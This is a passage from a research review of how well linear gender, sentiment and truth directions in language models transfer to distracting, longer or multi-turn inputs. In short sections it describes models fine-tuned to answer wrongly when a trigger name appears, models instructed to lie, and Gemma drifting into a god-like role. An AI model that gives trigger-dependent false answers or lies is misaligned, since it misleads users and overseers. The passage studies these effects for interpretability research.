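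Simpler formulas also score high. Binding alone reaches 0.70 to 0.98, depending on the model, and recency with stereotype reaches 0.915 to 0.994. Trinley and colleagues infer that binding contributes little. In OLMo-2-13B, dropping binding improved the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Adding a term should never worsen a formula's fit to the same data if the fitting has gone well, so this improvement more likely reflects the fitting or the choice of data than the model.

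The inference is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the two strongest models. After a distractor, choosing the most recent pronoun is always wrong, and a single default pronoun can't be right for "he", "she" and "they". A model that gets every subject pronoun right must be using the link between the person and the pronoun in some form.

### Irrelevant pronouns and shops

Irrelevant context changes the pronoun a model chooses even when the text never states the person's gender and there is no right answer. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five open models choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun in 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that ___ had completed the repair." In some runs, they first added a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" or "his" car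 will be ready. That pronoun refers to the customer and gives no information about the mechanic.

When an extra sentence referred to the customer with a pronoun, all five models became more likely to use the same gender for the mechanic, especially if the pronoun was feminine. Unrelated sentences without pronouns changed the distribution of answers much less. In four of the five models, choices made without the customer sentence correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. Adding that sentence weakened these correlations, which mostly disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun then predicted the answer better than the stereotype did.

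Simple repetition may not be the whole explanation. Kumar, Flint and colleagues tested mathematically whether each sentence has a fixed tendency that the extra pronoun merely shifts. This account failed to fit 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. But the result depended on which pronoun the prompt listed first. In OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs failed the test when the masculine pronoun came first, compared with only 3% when the feminine pronoun did. The study also had no human comparison, and the customer's pronoun might sway people too.

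The framing of a question has a similar effect. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six models about people with attributes such as long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender or looked like a test. Their shift score averaged about 0.5 in most models. They describe this as a changed pronoun in roughly half of the cases, but their formula measures how much probability moves between pronouns. For example, the score would be 0.5 if "he" fell from 80% to 30% and "they" rose from 10% to 60%. Prompts that looked more like tests tended to move probability from "he" to "they".

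The mere presence of an object or place in a scene can change the gender a model infers for a person. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models a sentence like "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. Averaged over the models, female answers rose from 14.2% with "Someone was walking down the street" to 34.8% when the scene contained something associated with women. Across all the concepts, including male-associated ones, mentioning the concept in the scene produced 73% of the shift that occurred when the person engaged with it, for example by shopping at the store.

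They measured the next word directly in four models without instruction training. The object in the scene shifted the log-odds between female and male words toward the stereotype by 0.66 on average, and engagement with it shifted them by 0.81. For comparison, swapping along the mean difference in the largest Pythia model shifted the pronoun log-odds by 1.37. The models and prompts differ, but the effect of a shop in the background is clearly not negligible. A small part of the shift toward "she" may come from the control sentences, because neutral places such as a coffee shop also raised the female words slightly.

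These prompts each mention only one person. In a companion experiment that didn't involve gender, Chen and colleagues used prompts with two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The models' answers for Michael were still closer in meaning to koalas than without Henry's sentence. In four of the nine models, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same person.

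Distracting context can change which pronoun a model favors before the gender direction is edited. If a short prompt and a longer one differ in a pronoun or the mention of a shop as well as in length, any of these differences could explain a different result after the edit. Researchers can address this by keeping the distracting material identical in both prompts of a contrastive pair and reporting the gap before and after the edit.

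### Two people and one coordinate

Suppose a text uses "she" for the technician and "he" for the customer, and the next word is a pronoun for the technician. Swapping the two pronouns changes the right answer from "she" to "he". Both versions mention one woman and one man, so a single number for how female the text is would be the same for both and couldn't determine the answer.

The model can do better by keeping the values at separate positions. Say the gender coordinate is +1 at "she" and −1 at "he", and that an attention head copies it to the last position, with weight a on the technician's pronoun and 1 − a on the customer's. The value that arrives is

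a·(+1) + (1 − a)·(−1) = 2a − 1.

With a = 0.9, the result is +0.8 and the model answers "she". With a = 0.3, the result is −0.4 and the model answers "he". The direction is correct in both cases, and a probe would identify the gender of each pronoun without error. The answer changes because a, the choice of person, depends on other information, such as the occupation or the order of the sentences.

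This affects each edit differently:

- If a swap changes only the technician's pronoun from "he" to "she", the value at the last position rises from −1 to 2a − 1, a change of 2a. With one person the change would be 2, so at a = 0.3 a perfect direction has 30% of its usual effect.
- Steering by c at every position gives 2a − 1 + c. A large enough c produces "she" for the technician, but it also makes the customer female.
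- Reversing the coordinate everywhere turns −0.4 into +0.4. The distracted model now gives the right pronoun, because two errors cancel.

A direction found from sentences like "She took" could therefore be the model's real gender direction and still not determine which pronoun the model chooses in a text about two people. This is an inference from the behavior and mechanisms described above, and the toy model leaves out a lot. A model might instead store gender separately for the first person mentioned and the second. A direction found from one-person sentences might then cover only one of them, and that gap would explain a failed edit.

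No published experiment appears to have taken a gender direction from one-person sentences and edited along it in prompts with two people and conflicting pronouns. Trinley and colleagues come closest, but they trained their subspaces on the two-person task itself. RUFF's texts could be used for this test because they come with and without distractors. Subject pronouns in Gemma-2-27B or Qwen2.5-72B would be a good place to start because both models already choose the right person there. If the edit failed to swap the pronoun, distraction could not explain the failure.

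## Whether directions for other concepts survive harder and longer inputs

Researchers have tested directions for sentiment and truth on whole reviews, multi-step questions and long conversations, while most tests of gender directions have used a sentence or two about one person. The results for other concepts suggest which changes to a prompt are harmless and which can make a direction fail or even give the opposite result, though they can't establish how a gender direction would behave on these longer inputs.

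### From a movie-review template to whole reviews

The closest parallel to Roger's experiment is a study of sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used one template, with sentences like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and negative versions, and fitted five kinds of direction to the activations at the adjective. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the classifier direction and the mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Even the least similar pair, DAS and k-means, had a similarity of 0.73.

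They then swapped along each direction in Pythia-1.4B, using both new sentences from the template and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence movie reviews. An effect of 100% means the swap exactly reverses the model's preference between positive and negative answers, and 50% means it removes the preference.

| Direction | Effect, template | Effect, Treebank | Answers flipped, template | Answers flipped, Treebank |
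|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Classifier | 71.1% | 30.8% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 27.5% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 17.8% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random vector | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

On the Treebank, every method lost more than half of its effect. DAS and the classifier each kept 43% and the mean difference kept 37%, so DAS doesn't seem to have overfitted to the template more than the others. In contrast, Roger found that on web text CDE did much worse but the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Counting flipped answers exaggerates DAS's lead, because an answer flips only if the swap moves the preference more than halfway.

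The test itself may explain some of the loss. The Treebank has no contrastive pairs, so Tigges and colleagues paired unrelated phrases with the same number of tokens. If "dull" is the second word of one phrase and "moving" is the fifth word of the other, swapping position by position puts the sentiment on unrelated words, so even a perfect direction could score below 100%.

Adding dimensions to DAS made transfer worse. With three dimensions, its effect on the template was still 110%, but it flipped only 39.4% of the Treebank answers, compared with 53.5% with one dimension. The extra dimensions presumably captured something specific to the template. Although Roger got clearer clusters with two gender directions than with one, the DAS result gives reason to doubt that a larger subspace would transfer better.

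Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) added a test on longer text in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the published version of the study. They took 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, most of them several sentences long, and removed the DAS direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the Treebank, the same edit lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop. Removing the directions found with a short template therefore still affected how the model classified whole reviews. The study didn't test whether a swap could reverse the classification of a whole review.

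The 2024 paper also has evidence on where a model stores information in longer prompts. In one set of stories, one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model predicts how one of them feels about an invitation. Pythia-2.8B had copied some of the sentiment to the punctuation after each statement. Tigges and colleagues found that editing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of editing the phrases before them when no irrelevant text followed the statements, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text did.

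If models handle gender in the same way, an edit at "She" alone might work in a short sentence but lose much of its effect in a paragraph, even if the direction is right. The story experiment replaced everything that attention could copy from a position, so it is evidence about where the information was but not about whether its direction stayed the same.

### Harder questions about truth

In 2023, a truth direction seemed able to carry over from easy to hard questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number had at most two digits, and tested them on Bob's hard sums, in which both numbers had at least four digits.

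The mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.81, logistic regression 0.74 and LDA 0.73, while the models' own answers reached 0.89 on hard sums in Alice's prompts. Probes in the middle layers carried over best, and those in later layers often followed Bob's wrong answers. On a mixture of 13 prompt formats, the mean difference scored only 0.74. The study covers one kind of task and tests whether the directions can be used to read information from the models, but not whether they can be used to control the models' output.

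In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) increased the number of steps needed to check a statement, whereas adding digits to a sum still leaves a single sum to check. They trained a separate logistic regression probe, without a constant term, at each layer of four Llama and Gemma models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and".

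Transfer failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", was almost perfect on new two-city statements, but its AUROC was only about 0.6 on lists of five cities. Training on five-city lists raised it only to about 0.75. The AUROC already dropped at three cities, possibly because the model can check two cities without counting. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic expressions with two operations scored about 0.65 on expressions with three.

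These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Mallen and Belrose chose sums that the models could mostly judge correctly, while Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the models' own performance to future work. If Llama can't count the cities correctly, its activations may contain no clear answer for any probe to find. The same problem arises for gender when a model chooses the wrong pronoun in a two-person prompt.

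A probe can also fail because its training sentences don't distinguish between two features. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn either t or t·p, because the two are equal on those statements, but they have opposite signs on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so they scored the false statement higher in nearly every true-false pair. In the middle layers they ranked the pairs correctly. The probes were already almost perfect on affirmative statements at layer 8, so that accuracy didn't show which layers' probes would transfer to negated statements.

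The instruction before a statement mattered too. Directions found with the question "Is the following correct?" had low cosine similarity to directions found without it, and probes trained without the question lost accuracy when it was present. But when Poulis and colleagues added a meaningless prefix with the same number of tokens, truth became readable at about the same layers as without a prefix, so the extra tokens alone were harmless. Sadeghi and Becker also found in their steering comparison that small changes to a prompt could matter.

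### When a conversation reverses a direction

A truth direction can even reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question with both answers. They then trained a regularized logistic regression to separate right from wrong answers using the activation at "Yes" or "No".

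They measured the separation by summing, over the questions,

φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer),

where φ is the classifier's raw score. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question contributes 5. If the scores change to −1 and 2 after a conversation, it contributes −3, and the classifier now labels the wrong answer as factual.

In the first test, the prompt stated that it was "opposite day" and included two reversed answers as examples. This was enough to make the sum negative on new science questions. However, the direction may not have represented factuality to begin with. In an ordinary prompt, the factual answer is also the one the model should give, so the classifier could have learned either property. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, which should favor a direction that represents factuality even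 when the expected answers are reversed.

The new direction still reversed in two role-play conversations. One was about the model's own consciousness, and in the other the model promoted the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The sum became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. The model's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

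| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Length can't explain the reversal, because the general questions came after the same long conversations. The effect appeared both when the researchers replayed a script from elsewhere and when Gemma wrote its own replies. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects, even one about a language model becoming conscious. When the model argued both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the scores moved back and forth with the side it was arguing. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction follows the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge.

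The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. The researchers also reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but that model answered the consciousness questions too inaccurately to be used in the longer test. If larger models adapt more to context, gender directions in GPT-2 and GPT-J may have looked more stable than they would in current models, but this is a guess based on three sizes of one model family.

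The tests above read the directions at the answer word, after the model has already received an answer. To test steering, the study fitted separate directions just before the answer. Without a conversation, steering along such a direction made the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made "yes" less likely on questions about chakras, but its effect on the consciousness questions was similar with and without the conversation. Belrose's theorem about steering along the mean difference doesn't rule out such a reversal, because the model may use another direction in the new context.

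*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that models whose parts communicate through linear interfaces must have directions that stay the same across contexts. This could be true even if a classifier trained on short questions fails on harder or longer inputs, because the classifier may have found a different direction.

### Directions that separate inside the model

A direction may carry over at one layer but not at another. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the mean difference between true and false statements at each layer under two prompts, one asking the model to be honest and one asking it to lie. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were roughly parallel when they first became clear. They diverged from about layer 9 of 32 and were nearly opposite by the later layers. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction to lie. It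 also appeared when the model had to judge left and right from another person's point of view, a task unrelated to truth.

Roger compared gender directions from different layers of GPT-J, whereas Yang and colleagues compared directions from two prompts at the same layer. If the directions for the two prompts diverge, a vector from one prompt can fail on the other even at the correct layer.

The study kept only the trials in which the model followed its instructions, so in the lying condition a true statement led to the answer "False". Any late activation that represents the coming answer must then reverse, which makes the reversal near the end less surprising. The two directions agreed in earlier layers, before the model had converted the fact into a lie, and this finding is more useful than the reversal.

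Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of a few attention heads in the honest run with those heads' average outputs from the lying run. This changed both the answers and the angle between the directions, while replacing the outputs of the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the behavior and the rotation probably have a common cause, but don't claim that the rotation causes the lie.

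*Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, introduces a method for concepts whose directions vary between contexts. The method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), splits a concept's representation into one direction shared by all the contexts and further directions specific to each. To see why this might help, suppose the mean difference is (4, 2) in one kind of sentence and (4, −2) in another. The shared part is (4, 0). A direction taken only from the first kind of sentence would also include the component (0, 2), which points the wrong way for the other kind.

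The paper tests CARE on subject–verb agreement and on detecting harmful prompts, using datasets where the concept correlates to varying degrees with some feature of the context. It reports that CARE remained reliable for readout and control when the context changed. Agreement is the closer parallel to gender, since a singular or plural subject determines the form of a later verb much as "She" determines a later "her". For gender, one could treat pronouns, names and professions as separate contexts and test the shared direction on a fourth kind of cue. This would work only if a useful shared direction exists, and the fitted model is also meant to help determine whether it does or whether the concept needs several directions.

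### Why gender might transfer better or worse

None of these studies tested gender, so the following are arguments and not findings.

Gender might transfer better than truth because English text states it so often and plainly. A model constantly has to choose between "he" and "she" during training, which should favor a representation that works in many kinds of text. Reading the gender of "She" also takes no counting or arithmetic, whereas the truth probes failed when checking took several steps. The cue is often binary too, so one direction could capture most of what matters for choosing between "he" and "she", though not for singular "they". Finally, a person's pronoun seldom changes within a text, which makes it more like the general facts that stayed stable in Gemma's conversations than the answers that changed with the model's role.

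Gender, however, belongs to a person, while the sentiment of a review or the truth of a statement belongs to the whole text. A longer text often mentions several people, and another person's pronoun can change the model's choice even before any edit. In sentences like "She took", the subject's gender is always the same as the gender of the most recent pronoun, just as t and t·p are the same in affirmative statements. A method applied to such sentences could find a direction for either one, and the difference would appear only in texts that mention someone else.

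Stereotypes are another reason to expect worse transfer. If the model represents a nurse's presumed gender partly through features of nursing, a direction learned from explicit pronouns would miss that part. A direction learned from sentences about nurses and mechanics would include it, but might transfer poorly to text that doesn't mention a person's job.
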